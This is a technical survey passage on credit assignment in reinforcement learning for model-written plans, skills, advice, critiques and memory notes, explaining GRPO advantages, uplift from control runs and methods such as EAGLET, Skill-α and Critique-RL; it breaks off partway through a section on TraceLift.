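# Credit assignment for generated artifacts: telling useful plans, skills and memories from lucky success downstream

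## The problem: rewarding a text for what another agent does with it

Language models now write many texts for other AI agents to use, such as plans for long tasks, instruction files and notes to consult later. A developer can train a model to write better ones by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The reward usually comes from the other agent's result. Credit assignment for generated artifacts is the problem of working out how much of that result the text caused.

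Suppose an agent in a text-based household simulator has to put a clean mug on the desk. A model writes a plan that starts in the bedroom, but the agent disregards it, walks to the kitchen, finds a mug, washes it and sets it on the desk. The simulator reports success, the plan gets a reward of 1, and training makes the model more likely to write similar plans. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* that a capable agent can fall back on its own planning ability and finish the task, so that a poor plan receives a high reward.

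### From task to reward

The generator, which is the model in training, reads a task and writes an artifact, meaning any text or program that an agent will use in a later task. A second model, the executor, receives the task and the artifact and makes one complete attempt, called a rollout. A checker, such as a unit test, an answer key or a simulator, then turns the rollout into an outcome reward, a number that depends only on whether, or how well, the executor did the task. Only the generator learns from this reward. The executor is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. If it is a commercial model available only through an API, the people training the generator could not change its weights anyway.

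Plans fit this chain directly. Si and colleagues trained a planner for frozen agents that run simulated science experiments, do household chores and shop on a mock website. In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Shen, Piao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to build skill files one edit at a time for a fixed GPT-4o agent. A skill file is a reusable document of procedures that goes into an agent's context before it starts work.

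Advice works the same way, except that the generator writes new advice for each input. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu et al., 2025) trains a small model to advise a frozen GPT-4o mini on translating Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and rewards the advisor based on the overlap between the translation and a reference. When the artifact is a critique, the executor makes a first attempt before seeing the critique. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic comments on an answer, a fixed model revises the answer, and the critic's reward can be the correctness of the revision.

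Memory notes add a delay between writing a text and using it. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a memory manager that decides what to add, update or delete as a conversation goes on. In one example, a user mentions adopting a dog named Buddy and, in a later session, another named Scout. If the manager treats the second remark as a correction and overwrites the first, the frozen answering agent will later find only one dog in the notes. The manager's reward is 1 if that agent's answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

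### How the reward changes the generator

Write $x$ for the task, $z$ for the artifact, $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ for the probability that a generator with weights $\theta$ writes $z$, and $R$ for the reward of the rollout that followed. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J$, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\big]$$

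The second factor is the change in weights that would make this artifact more probable. The reward sets how far the update moves the weights in that direction. The executor enters the formula only through $R$, so the generator gets a single number for whatever the executor did with the artifact, even if the executor never read it.

Most of the work on artifacts uses a variant of this rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which dates from 2024. The generator writes several artifacts for the same task, each one gets its own rollout, and the training program subtracts the group's mean reward, the group baseline, from each reward. In the usual version, which Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, set out in its simplest form, it then divides by the group's standard deviation:

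$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The result is the advantage, $A_i$, which replaces $R$ in the policy gradient. Artifacts that did better than their siblings become more probable, and the others become less probable. Suppose the generator writes four plans for the mug task.

| Plan | What the executor did | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
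| A: right room | followed it, succeeded | 1 | +0.5 |
| B: wrong room | ignored it, succeeded | 1 | +0.5 |
| C: right room | followed it, fumbled the last step | 0 | −0.5 |
| D: wrong room | followed it, ran out of time | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so plans A and B each get an advantage of +1, and plans C and D each get −1. A and C give the same guidance but get opposite advantages, and so do B and D, so training on this group teaches nothing about which room to start in.

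The baseline does help when every rollout succeeds. If all four had succeeded, the mean would have been 1 and every advantage zero, so training makes the ignored plan in the opening example more likely only if another plan in its group failed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text the same advantage. If a plan has nine sensible steps and one harmful one, training therefore makes all ten more likely or all ten less likely.

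### An old problem

Researchers met this difficulty long before language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". A program that wins a long board game gets one result at the end, with no direct evidence of which moves produced it. Much of the later literature treats this as a problem of linking actions to consequences that arrive much later. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that weak, late feedback makes it hard to tell lucky outcomes from those caused by informed decisions, and the same difficulty applies to artifacts.

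The closer ancestor is work on many learners that share one score. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked what reward to give each agent in a large system, such as the routers of a communication network, so that the whole system does well when every agent pursues its own reward. If every agent receives the full system score, its own contribution is hard to distinguish from the effects of all the others. The difference reward was designed to fix this. One version, which *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls "wonderful life utility", is the system's actual score minus the score it would have had with the agent's effects removed, loosely as if the agent had never existed. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, agents usually learn far better from this reward than from the shared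 score, and an agent that increases it never harms the system as a whole.

A generator and its executor form a team of two, and the outcome reward is the team's score. An agent's contribution to a team can be measured by subtracting the team's score without that agent from its score with it. Uplift measures a text's contribution in the same way, as the executor's success rate with the artifact minus its success rate without it.

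Zhang proves that without such a comparison, a record of text, actions and outcomes can leave open even whether an action deserves credit or blame. An agent might act one way when some hidden condition holds and another way when it does not, and succeed every time. Its record is equally consistent with the first action helping on average and with it doing harm on average, because the record never shows what the other action would have done in the same circumstances. This is less of a problem when training a generator than when reading old logs. The generator samples its artifacts at random for the same task, so no hidden condition affects the sampling, though each artifact is still tested only in its own rollout.

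### Where lucky success comes from

A lucky success is one the artifact did not help produce. It can have several causes, and a fix for one may not work for another.

Chance is the variation that remains when the task, the executor and the artifact all stay the same. Executors usually sample their outputs partly at random, and many environments add noise, so the same plan can succeed in one rollout and fail in the next. If an executor solves a task half the time unaided, a useless plan will get full reward in about half of its rollouts. Running the executor several times on each artifact reduces the error from chance but takes more computation.

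On an easy task, almost any executor succeeds with almost any artifact, so more rollouts only confirm the high success rate and don't show whether the artifact helped. One reason Shen and colleagues give for not rewarding a skill edit by the result alone is that a correct answer may come from an easy query or from the agent's own capability. Similarly, when the first answer is already right, a critic that says nothing of substance still gets full reward as long as the executor keeps the answer. *Critique-RL* reports that critics trained only on the results of the executor's attempts could become overly conservative, encouraging it to leave its answers alone. Within a group, all samples share the same task, so the baseline cancels the effect of its ease. Comparing artifacts across tasks, for instance by keeping whichever skills have the highest success rates, brings that effect back.

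A capable executor has the same effect on tasks that are hard for others. In the experiments of Si and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 84.5 out of 100 on the three benchmarks with no plan, against 39.5 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so nearly any plan given to GPT-5 would look good. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-8B revised its own drafts on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing. Its score rose by 0.97 points with no critique and by 2.78 with a critique written for that draft by their trained critic, so about a third of the apparent gain occurred without any feedback.

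Even a harmful artifact can be rewarded in this way. Asawa and colleagues had an untrained advisor comment on GPT-4.1 mini's first attempts at tax calculations from the RuleArena benchmark. Accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0% on a small test set of 25 problems. Although the advice did harm on balance, a reward based on outcomes would still have been positive in more than half the cases.

A good artifact can also be followed by failure, like plan C in the table, either by chance or because the executor is too weak to carry out sound guidance. Kim and colleagues held the critique fixed and swapped the model that did the revising. Larger models followed the same critique more closely and improved more, so the critique's reward would have depended heavily on which model received it. Some designers respond by judging smaller units. In *AdMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, a critic scores each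 action on its own consequences, so that a good step in a failed task isn't penalized and a lucky one in a successful task isn't rewarded.

### What goes wrong in practice

Agents often store skills and notes in libraries and retrieve them for later tasks, so a text that was rewarded by luck stays available to the next agent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists the build-up of poor skills as an open problem, since new skills can arrive faster than anyone can check them and the poor ones make retrieval noisier. *HyperSkill* (2026) adds that poor entries can mislead later decisions when agents keep retrieving them. Neither paper attributes these problems to lucky rewards in particular, and redundant skills would explain part of the clutter. But the usual clean-up rules use the same task outcomes as the rewards. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a system for web agents, quarantines skills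 whose recent success rate drops below 60%, so a useless skill that agents mostly retrieve for easy tasks would pass.

Replacing the executor, which developers do often, can also cause trouble, because an artifact whose record reflects the old executor's ability won't help a new one. Measured gains have varied with the executor but not disappeared. Si and colleagues' planner added an average of 19.9 points to Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 to GPT-4.1 and 3.6 to GPT-5. The Kalamang advisor raised GPT-4o mini's translation score by 12.7 points and GPT-5's by only 1.6. On the tax problems, however, a trained advisor helped the newer model more, adding 18.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 12.0 for GPT-4.1 mini, the model it had trained with. Shrinking gains are weak evidence of lucky success, because a stronger executor has less room to improve and may already have the information the artifact provides.

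People also read these texts, and they tend to assume that a plan or chain of reasoning explains what the agent did. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat reasoning as an artifact that a planner writes for a frozen executor, and they argue that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce reasoning that is "right for the wrong reasons". It seems, then, that a reviewer who approves a plan in an agent's log may be approving text that had no effect on what the agent did.

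Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, measured a closely related gap. Their agent, built on the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, looks through the pages of a long document, writes down its findings and answers a question, with no separate executor. They then gave a second model the question and the notes, but not the pages. For 43 of the 172 questions that the agent had answered correctly (25%), the second model could not recover the answer from the notes. When they gave the agent the right pages at the start, the figure was 77 of 181 (42.5%). Rewarding correct answers would have meant treating all of those notes as good.

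## What the outcome alone can teach

Lucky successes reward useless artifacts, but they don't necessarily mislead training. If good and useless artifacts are equally likely to succeed by luck, the luck is noise, which averages out over many rollouts and only slows learning. If the wrong artifacts consistently succeed by luck more often, the luck is a bias, and more training makes the generator worse. Luck is noise as long as the executor is frozen and the artifacts are compared on the same task.

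### Why luck averages out

Write $q(x,z)$ for the executor's success rate on task $x$ with artifact $z$, and $q_0(x)$ for its success rate with no artifact. The uplift is $u(x,z) = q(x,z) - q_0(x)$, and the reward of a single rollout splits into three parts:

$$R = q_0(x) + u(x,z) + \varepsilon$$

The term $q_0(x)$ covers both the ease of the task and the executor's own ability. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is chance, the difference between this rollout's result and the average result for the same task and artifact, so it averages zero. Because the executor is frozen, $q_0(x)$ is the same for every artifact written for the task. The artifact with the highest average reward therefore also has the highest uplift, even if nobody has measured $q_0(x)$.

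The same holds for the training update. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled text leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The success rate without the artifact is such a baseline, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[u(x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

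So on average, rewarding the outcome moves the generator's weights in the same direction as rewarding the true uplift would. The harmful tax advice described earlier still earned a reward in more than half the cases, but better advice would have earned one more often.

This only works if luck is independent across rollouts. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that when models trained on math problems with wrong reference answers, performance fell by up to 11.4% as the share of wrong answers grew. Rewarding only the correct format worked better than rewarding agreement with wrong answers. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, so extra rollouts reinforce it. A checker that always accepted a certain faulty result would likewise reinforce the artifacts that led to it.

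### Why no single success can be labeled lucky

Average outcomes can show which artifacts help, but not which individual successes they caused. A success was lucky if the same rollout would have succeeded without the artifact, but that version of the rollout is never observed. Rerunning the executor without the artifact can't recover it, because the new rollout has its own chance events.

Suppose an executor succeeds 60% of the time without an artifact and 70% of the time with it. If the artifact never spoils a rollout that would have succeeded, then 60 of every 70 successes, or 86%, would have happened anyway. But if, in every 100 rollouts, it rescues all 40 that would have failed and spoils 30 of the 60 that would have succeeded, then only 30 of the 70 successes, or 43%, would have happened anyway. Both cases produce the same two success rates, so even a very large number of ordinary rollouts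 can't show what share of the successes was lucky.

### How many rollouts it takes

With a useless artifact, the executor might succeed 60% of the time, and with a good one 70%, a larger uplift than Si and colleagues' planner gave GPT-4.1. With one rollout each, the good artifact gets the higher reward 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4) and the useless one gets it 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3). The other 54% are ties, mostly because both succeed. When the rewards differ, the useless artifact gets the higher one 39% of the time.

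With $n$ rollouts per artifact, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}}$$

The ten-point gap equals two standard errors when $n$ is 180, and the good artifact then comes out ahead about 98% of the time. An 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level requires about 350 rollouts per artifact.

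If half of the artifacts are good, the overall success rate is 65% and the variance of the reward is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. The difference between good and useless artifacts contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation in rewards, and chance accounts for the rest.

GRPO, the group-based training rule, makes equally large updates when the differences within a group are due to chance. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of an update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the rollouts succeed. Eight equally useless plans with four lucky successes would therefore produce a full-sized step in an arbitrary direction. A group produces no step if all its rewards are identical, but at a 65% success rate this happens in only 3% of groups of eight.

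Training can still work, because updates in arbitrary directions tend to cancel out, while small updates toward good artifacts add up. It also doesn't need 180 rollouts for each artifact, because an update that makes one plan more likely also makes similar plans more likely on other tasks. Asawa and colleagues estimate that a run with 200 training examples, 20 passes through them and groups of eight takes 32,000 calls to the executor, or 160 rollouts per example. That is too few to rank even two artifacts reliably on a single example, but 32,000 rollouts are plenty if the same kind of advice helps on all 200 examples.

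In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how much unreliable rewards slow GRPO down. They define $J$ as the chance that a good output gets a reward minus the chance that a bad one does. In their model, good outputs eventually take over whenever $J$ is above zero, and noise changes only how long that takes. Training takes about twice as many steps at $J = 0.5$ as with perfect rewards. In the example above, $J$ is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so by the same rule training would take about ten times as long, and the last useless artifacts would disappear more slowly still. They tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, as it learned to write Python code. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

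But a real training run has a fixed budget and may end before the good artifacts take over. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and inverted some of the test results. When they did this for a random 10% of individual rollouts, the kind of error most like luck, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 with clean rewards, though they did only two such runs. When they inverted whole groups at once, the average loss was about two points or less at error rates up to 30%, but performance dropped substantially at 40%. At that rate, the average advantage is a fifth of its clean value. The signal is even weaker in the 60/70 example, so a budget that is enough for clean rewards could be far too small.

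### A test with earned and random rewards

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small environment called SkillLuck to test whether learning methods can tell earned rewards from random ones. It doesn't include a language model. An agent takes 100 actions, and the first one selects a branch. On the skill branch, the final action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the agent gets a reward of about 1 half the time, whatever it does. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and then the right final action.

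Their method replays an episode with some of the agent's actions changed and, where possible, the same random events. It then divides the difference in reward among the actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Keeping the random events the same helps isolate the effect of an action. In one of their examples, a coin flip adds 100 to the reward for heads and nothing for tails, and the right action adds 1. The total reward depends almost entirely on the flip, but under the same flip the right action always earns exactly 1 more than the wrong one.

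Li and colleagues ran SkillLuck 50 times per condition. Without added noise, several earlier methods did as well as theirs or better. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the reward at every step. Over a whole episode, the noise has a standard deviation of almost 30, while the skill branch is worth only about half a point more than the luck branch. With this noise, their method did better than all the others, and both PPO, which GRPO is based on, and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, failed. In a simpler environment, where only the first of 100 actions mattered, the new method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%.

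They also prove that their credits and the raw reward give the same expected gradient. REINFORCE's updates therefore pointed in the right direction on average, but it still failed within its 3,000 episodes. So noise can make training fail in practice even when the gradient estimate is unbiased.

The same method would be hard to use on artifacts. It needs a simulator that can restart from a given state, and it can reuse a random event only while the replay is in the same state as the original episode. An artifact is in the executor's context from the start, so removing it changes every later state. The replay would draw new random events throughout, and little of the noise would cancel.

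### Where outcome reward was enough

Advisor Models (Asawa et al., first released October 2025) rewards the advisor only for the executor's final result, whether or not the executor followed the advice. On the tax problems, GPT-4.1 mini was less accurate with the untrained advisor (52.0%) than alone. After 40 passes through 75 training examples, accuracy with the advisor rose to 76.8%, well above GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy alone. On Kalamang translation, an untrained advisor made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini's score, so nearly all of the 12.7-point gain came from training.

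The gap on the tax problems is much wider than ten points, so by the formula above, telling the trained advisor from the untrained one takes about 28 rollouts with each instead of 180. Chance also affected some of the rewards less. In one task, the advisor had to discover how long a review each person preferred, the executor wrote the review, and the reward depended on how close the review came to that length. The trained advisor averaged 0.94 out of 1.

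Asawa and colleagues point out that judging advice by a single response still gives a high-variance reward. They considered averaging several responses to each piece of advice but found it too expensive. To reduce waste on their software engineering task, they dropped every training problem that the executor had failed in all five attempts without advice. The trained advisor then cut the average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4, while the share of issues resolved stayed at 61.2%.

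Training an advisor for GPT-4o mini brought no significant improvement on the math benchmark MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the advisor having no knowledge to add to the executor's. If so, every piece of advice had an uplift near zero, and even high rewards gave the generator no useful training signal. On tasks where training worked, the results show that the advice became useful on average, but not that each rewarded piece was useful.

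### Where part of the job went unlearned

A critic has to judge whether an answer is right and, if it isn't, explain how to fix it. *Critique-RL*, which appeared in October 2025, tested whether a critic can learn both from the executor's results. The researchers fine-tuned an executor to follow critiques and then froze it. In a first experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school math, they tried three rewards:

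- the correctness of the revised answer
- the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original
- 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 if the revised answer was wrong

The first two rewards both produced the overly conservative critics mentioned earlier. The gradient argument predicts this similarity, because the original answer exists before the critic writes anything, so subtracting its score only changes the baseline. Under the third reward, critics pushed for changes too often and spoiled correct answers. Under all three, critics got better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognizing the other kind.

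The researchers' method adds a direct reward for the verdict. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward of 1 whenever its verdict on the original answer agrees with the checker. The second stage also rewards the critic when the revised answer is correct. The verdict reward and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model keep the critic's verdicts from becoming less accurate during this stage. The table compares this method with Retroformer and CTRL, two earlier methods that reward critics for outcomes, using Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH benchmark.

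| Critic | Revised answers correct | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained on example critiques only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Retroformer | 52.3% | 68.0% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Outcome rewards improved the verdicts by less than four points over training on examples alone. The three reinforcement learning methods also use different algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. But when the researchers removed the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage of their own method on the 3B model, correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7% and correct revisions from 48.6% to 47.3%.

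The outcome reward looks like a weak signal rather than a misleading one. Better verdicts went with better revisions, so the reward did favor them, but apparently too weakly for the critic to learn them in the training it had. The signal can be very weak. With a stronger executor, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the TheoremQA benchmark, Critique-RL's verdicts were correct 51.1% of the time and CTRL's 21.3%, yet the share of correct revisions differed by only 1.4 points. By the same formula as before, that difference would take about 8,800 rollouts with each critic to reach two standard errors.

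*Critique-RL* also gives a rough idea of how often a poor artifact precedes a success. The researchers collected 600 critiques after which the executor changed a wrong answer to a right one, then gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and asked it to grade the critiques. It rated 93.3% as high quality, so about one success in fifteen followed a critique that did not earn that rating. Even a high-quality critique may not have caused the correction.

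### When noise becomes bias

Averaging over many rollouts doesn't remove luck when artifacts are used on different tasks. Suppose a skill library ranks its skills by success rate. A useless skill used on tasks that the executor solves 90% of the time without help will rank above a skill that raises success on hard tasks from 30% to 45%, and more rollouts will only make that wrong ranking more certain.

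GRPO avoids this mistake, but difficulty still affects how much each task counts. Bay and Yearick show that dividing by the group's standard deviation overweights very easy and very hard tasks. A one-point improvement counts 2.3 times as much on a task with a 95% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate. If seven of eight rollouts succeed, the artifact in the failed one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, even though a single failure on an easy task may well be chance. On average, GRPO still favors the better artifact for each task, but the weighting distorts which tasks the generator improves on. The variant Dr. GRPO removes this distortion by leaving out the division.

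Groups with identical rewards drop out of training, which causes a different distortion. On a task with a 5% success rate, only about a third of groups of eight contain a success, and the average success rate in those groups is 15%, so each success is measured against a baseline that is too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that successes get too little credit on hard tasks and too much on sufficiently easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. This bias is the opposite of what is needed for judging artifacts, because a success on an easy task is more likely to have happened without the artifact.

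Bias also appears when several artifacts share one outcome, because a useless note that always accompanies a good plan will have the same success record as the plan.

Finally, the executor may change during training. If its unaided success rate rises from 60% to 75%, a useless artifact tested late will have a better record than a good one that scored 70% early on. A library that pools results from different versions of the executor has this problem, which can be avoided by comparing artifacts only with others tested at the same time. An artifact's true uplift can also change as the executor learns to do without it. Rad and colleagues similarly note that $J$ in their model can drift during training, and that it gives the direction of learning only at a given moment.

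## Comparing runs with and without the artifact

The direct way to avoid rewarding an artifact for lucky success is to also run the executor without it and use the difference in results as the reward. Five methods released between October 2025 and October 2026 train on some version of this comparison. The extra runs take a lot of compute, and in the simplest design they have no effect on training, because GRPO's group baseline cancels out their contribution to the reward.

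### Estimating uplift

Nobody knows an artifact's true uplift, $u(x,z)$, so a training program estimates it by running the executor $K$ times with the artifact and $K$ times without it:

$$\hat{u}(x,z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x,z) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x,\varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no artifact, and the runs without one are the control runs. The estimate is correct on average if the artifact is the only systematic difference between the two sets of runs, so both sets must use the same executor, task, checker and sampling settings.

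Several artifacts for one task can share the control runs, so $M$ artifacts need $(M+1)K$ rollouts. Eight artifacts with three runs per condition need 27 rollouts, compared with eight for a plain outcome reward.

Estimates from so few runs are still rough. In the earlier example, with success rates of 60% and 70%, eight runs per condition estimate the 10-point uplift with a standard error of 24 points. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this instability with four candidate skills per task. Two independent estimates of the same skill's uplift were both non-zero but had opposite signs 23% of the time with one run per condition, and 16% of the time with eight. All four skills got the same estimate on 68% of tasks with one run per condition, and still did on 45% with eight runs per condition, which took 40 extra rollouts per task.

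### When the comparison cancels

Suppose a training program subtracts the same control rate $b$ from every reward in a group. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean:

$$(r_i - b) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j - b) = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

The control rate cancels when the group mean is subtracted. The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every advantage is the same as it would be without control runs, however accurate the estimate of $b$ is. For the four mug plans, subtracting a control rate of 0.6 turns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 into 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Their mean is −0.1, so the differences from the mean are still +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

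Giving each artifact its own control run prevents the exact cancellation, but chance variation in the control runs then adds noise without changing the average update. At a 60% success rate, the variance of each reward doubles from 0.24 to 0.48.

The success rate without the artifact therefore affects what the generator learns only if the method does more than subtract it within a group. For example, the method can turn the comparison into a yes-or-no reward, multiply the difference by another score, or use the difference to compare artifacts written for different tasks.

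### Rewarding only a win over the control run

EAGLET, the planner-training method that Si and colleagues released in October 2025, tests each plan on two executors: the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a stronger version already trained with reinforcement learning on the same kinds of tasks. Each executor attempts the task once with the plan and once without. The plan earns 1 from that executor if the run with the plan scores strictly higher, and 0 otherwise. Each of these scores is multiplied by a speed bonus, and the plan's total reward is the sum of the two results plus a point for correct formatting. Testing a group of eight plans takes 32 executor runs, or 18 if the plans share the runs without a plan.

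On the household simulator ALFWorld, a run scores either 0 or 1, so a plan can beat the control run only if the control run failed. If the plans share a control run and it succeeds, they all get zero from that executor. If it fails, each plan whose own run succeeds gets the reward, as it would under a plain outcome reward. Apart from the speed bonus, then, the comparison doesn't change which plans the reward favors for a given executor and task. It only gives less weight to tasks the executor can already do unaided.

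This makes it hard to tell useful plans from useless ones with a strong executor. In rooms like those used in training, the stronger executor succeeded 85.2% of the time without a plan and 88.6% with one from EAGLET's finished planner. A useless plan would therefore win the comparison 12.6% of the time (0.148 × 0.852), and one of EAGLET's plans 13.1%. For the weaker executor, whose success rate rose from 22.9% to 54.3%, a useless plan would win 17.7% of the time and one of EAGLET's plans 41.9%.

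Si and colleagues trained planners with several versions of the reward and gave the plans to GPT-4.1. Without a plan, GPT-4.1 averaged 75.5 on ALFWorld.

| Reward for the planner | Average with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 79.6 |
| Weaker executor's result, no control run | 81.5 |
| Comparison on the weaker executor | 82.7 |
| Comparison on the stronger executor | 80.0 |
| Comparison on both | 84.0 |

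As expected, training with the comparison on the stronger executor alone barely improved on the planner that had no reinforcement learning. On the weaker executor, the comparison scored 1.2 points higher than the plain reward, or about three of the 274 test tasks. Some of that gain may come from the speed bonus, which the plain reward didn't include.

The bonus is $1.2^{\,n-m}$, where $n$ is the number of steps the executor took without the plan and $m$ is the number with it. If the control run fails after all 30 steps, a plan that leads to success in 25 steps gets about 2.5, and one that does so in 16 gets about 12.8. But a plan that shortens a successful run from 25 steps to 10 gets nothing on ALFWorld, because the run with the plan doesn't score higher than the control run. Removing the bonus lowered GPT-4.1's average by less than a point and lengthened its runs by about one step.

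The researchers also used control runs to filter the example plans they first trained the planner on. They discarded any plan that lowered either executor's score. Ties passed, so at the success rates above, a useless plan would pass about 72% of the time with one run per condition. The filter still seems to have helped, since skipping it lowered the final average from 84.0 to 81.7.

EAGLET reports an eightfold saving in training because it needed about 50 iterations, compared with about 400 for reinforcement learning on the executor itself. But those 400 iterations also produced the stronger executor, and the comparison doesn't count them toward EAGLET's total.

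### Rewarding an edit over the old version

Skill-α, which Shen and colleagues released in August 2026, applies the same kind of test to edits of a skill file. The generator reads the current skill and some new evidence, such as part of a document or records of earlier attempts. It then adds, rewrites, merges or deletes a section, or leaves the skill alone. GPT-4o attempts a related task once with the old skill and once with the edited one. The edit earns 1 if the second run scores higher and 0 if it ties or scores lower. Eight candidate edits share one run with the old skill, so each group of eight takes up to nine GPT-4o runs.

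If $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ are the success rates with the old and edited skills, and the outcome is simply success or failure, Shen and colleagues show that the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = (1 - q_{\text{old}})\,q_{\text{new}}$$

An edit earns the reward only when the old skill fails and the new one succeeds. If the old skill succeeds 60% of the time, an edit that changes nothing of substance earns the reward 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A good edit that raises success to 70% earns it 28% of the time, and a harmful one that lowers success to 50% earns it 20%. The reward ranks the three edits correctly on average, but a rewarded edit may well have been lucky. The researchers note that the reward isn't a signed estimate of improvement.

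Leaving the skill unchanged earns a reward of 1 if no edit in the group beats the control run. Whenever the control run succeeds, then, leaving the skill unchanged earns the reward and every edit gets nothing. If the control run succeeds 60% of the time, making no edit would earn the reward at least 60% of the time, more than twice as often as the edit that raises success to 70%, so a generator trained on such tasks would learn to stop editing.

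Shen and colleagues largely avoided this by testing edits on tasks where earlier attempts had failed or only partly succeeded, at least on SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet editing) and τ²-bench (simulated customer service). In the final training run, doing nothing made up 11.5% of the valid candidates and earned the reward 9.5% of the time, so it did not become the dominant choice.

To test the reward, the researchers compared it with directly rewarding the score the executor got with the edited skill, both with and without the option to do nothing. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates with the resulting skills. CL-Bench tests learning from documents.

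| Reward | Can leave skill alone | CL-Bench | SpreadsheetBench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Yes | 10.4% | 27.5% | 55.8% |
| Comparison | No | 9.6% | 22.0% | 53.3% |
| Direct | Yes | 3.7% | 17.0% | 46.7% |
| Direct | No | 5.1% | 19.0% | 48.3% |
| No skill at all | – | 8.6% | 18.0% | 33.3% |

The fairest test of the comparison leaves out the special rule for doing nothing, and the comparison then scores 4.4, 3.0 and 5.0 points higher. On SpreadsheetBench and τ²-bench, outcomes are binary, so by the cancellation argument the two rewards favor the same edits within a group whenever the control run fails. The gain on these two benchmarks must therefore come from skipping groups where the old skill already worked, or from chance. A three-point gap on SpreadsheetBench is six of 200 tasks.

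On CL-Bench, however, the score is the fraction of a checklist that the answer satisfies, so the threshold discards information about how much the score changed. In one example, deleting a misleading section raised the score from 0.23 to 0.29 and earned the same reward as a rise from 0 to 1 would have. Small random differences in a graded score can also decide the comparison.

The complete method gave steady results over three training runs with different random seeds and test queries, averaging 26.7% on SpreadsheetBench and 56.7% on τ²-bench. The skills also raised the τ²-bench score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an executor not used in training, from 63.3% to 70.8%.

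### Multiplying uplift by a quality score

TraceLift, the method that Han and colleagues released in mid-2026, trains a planner to write reasoning for a frozen executor. Half of the reward is the executor's outcome. The other half is the uplift multiplied by a quality score:

$$\text{reward}_i = 0.5\,R_i + 0.5\,s_i\,(\hat{p}_i - \hat{p}_0)$$

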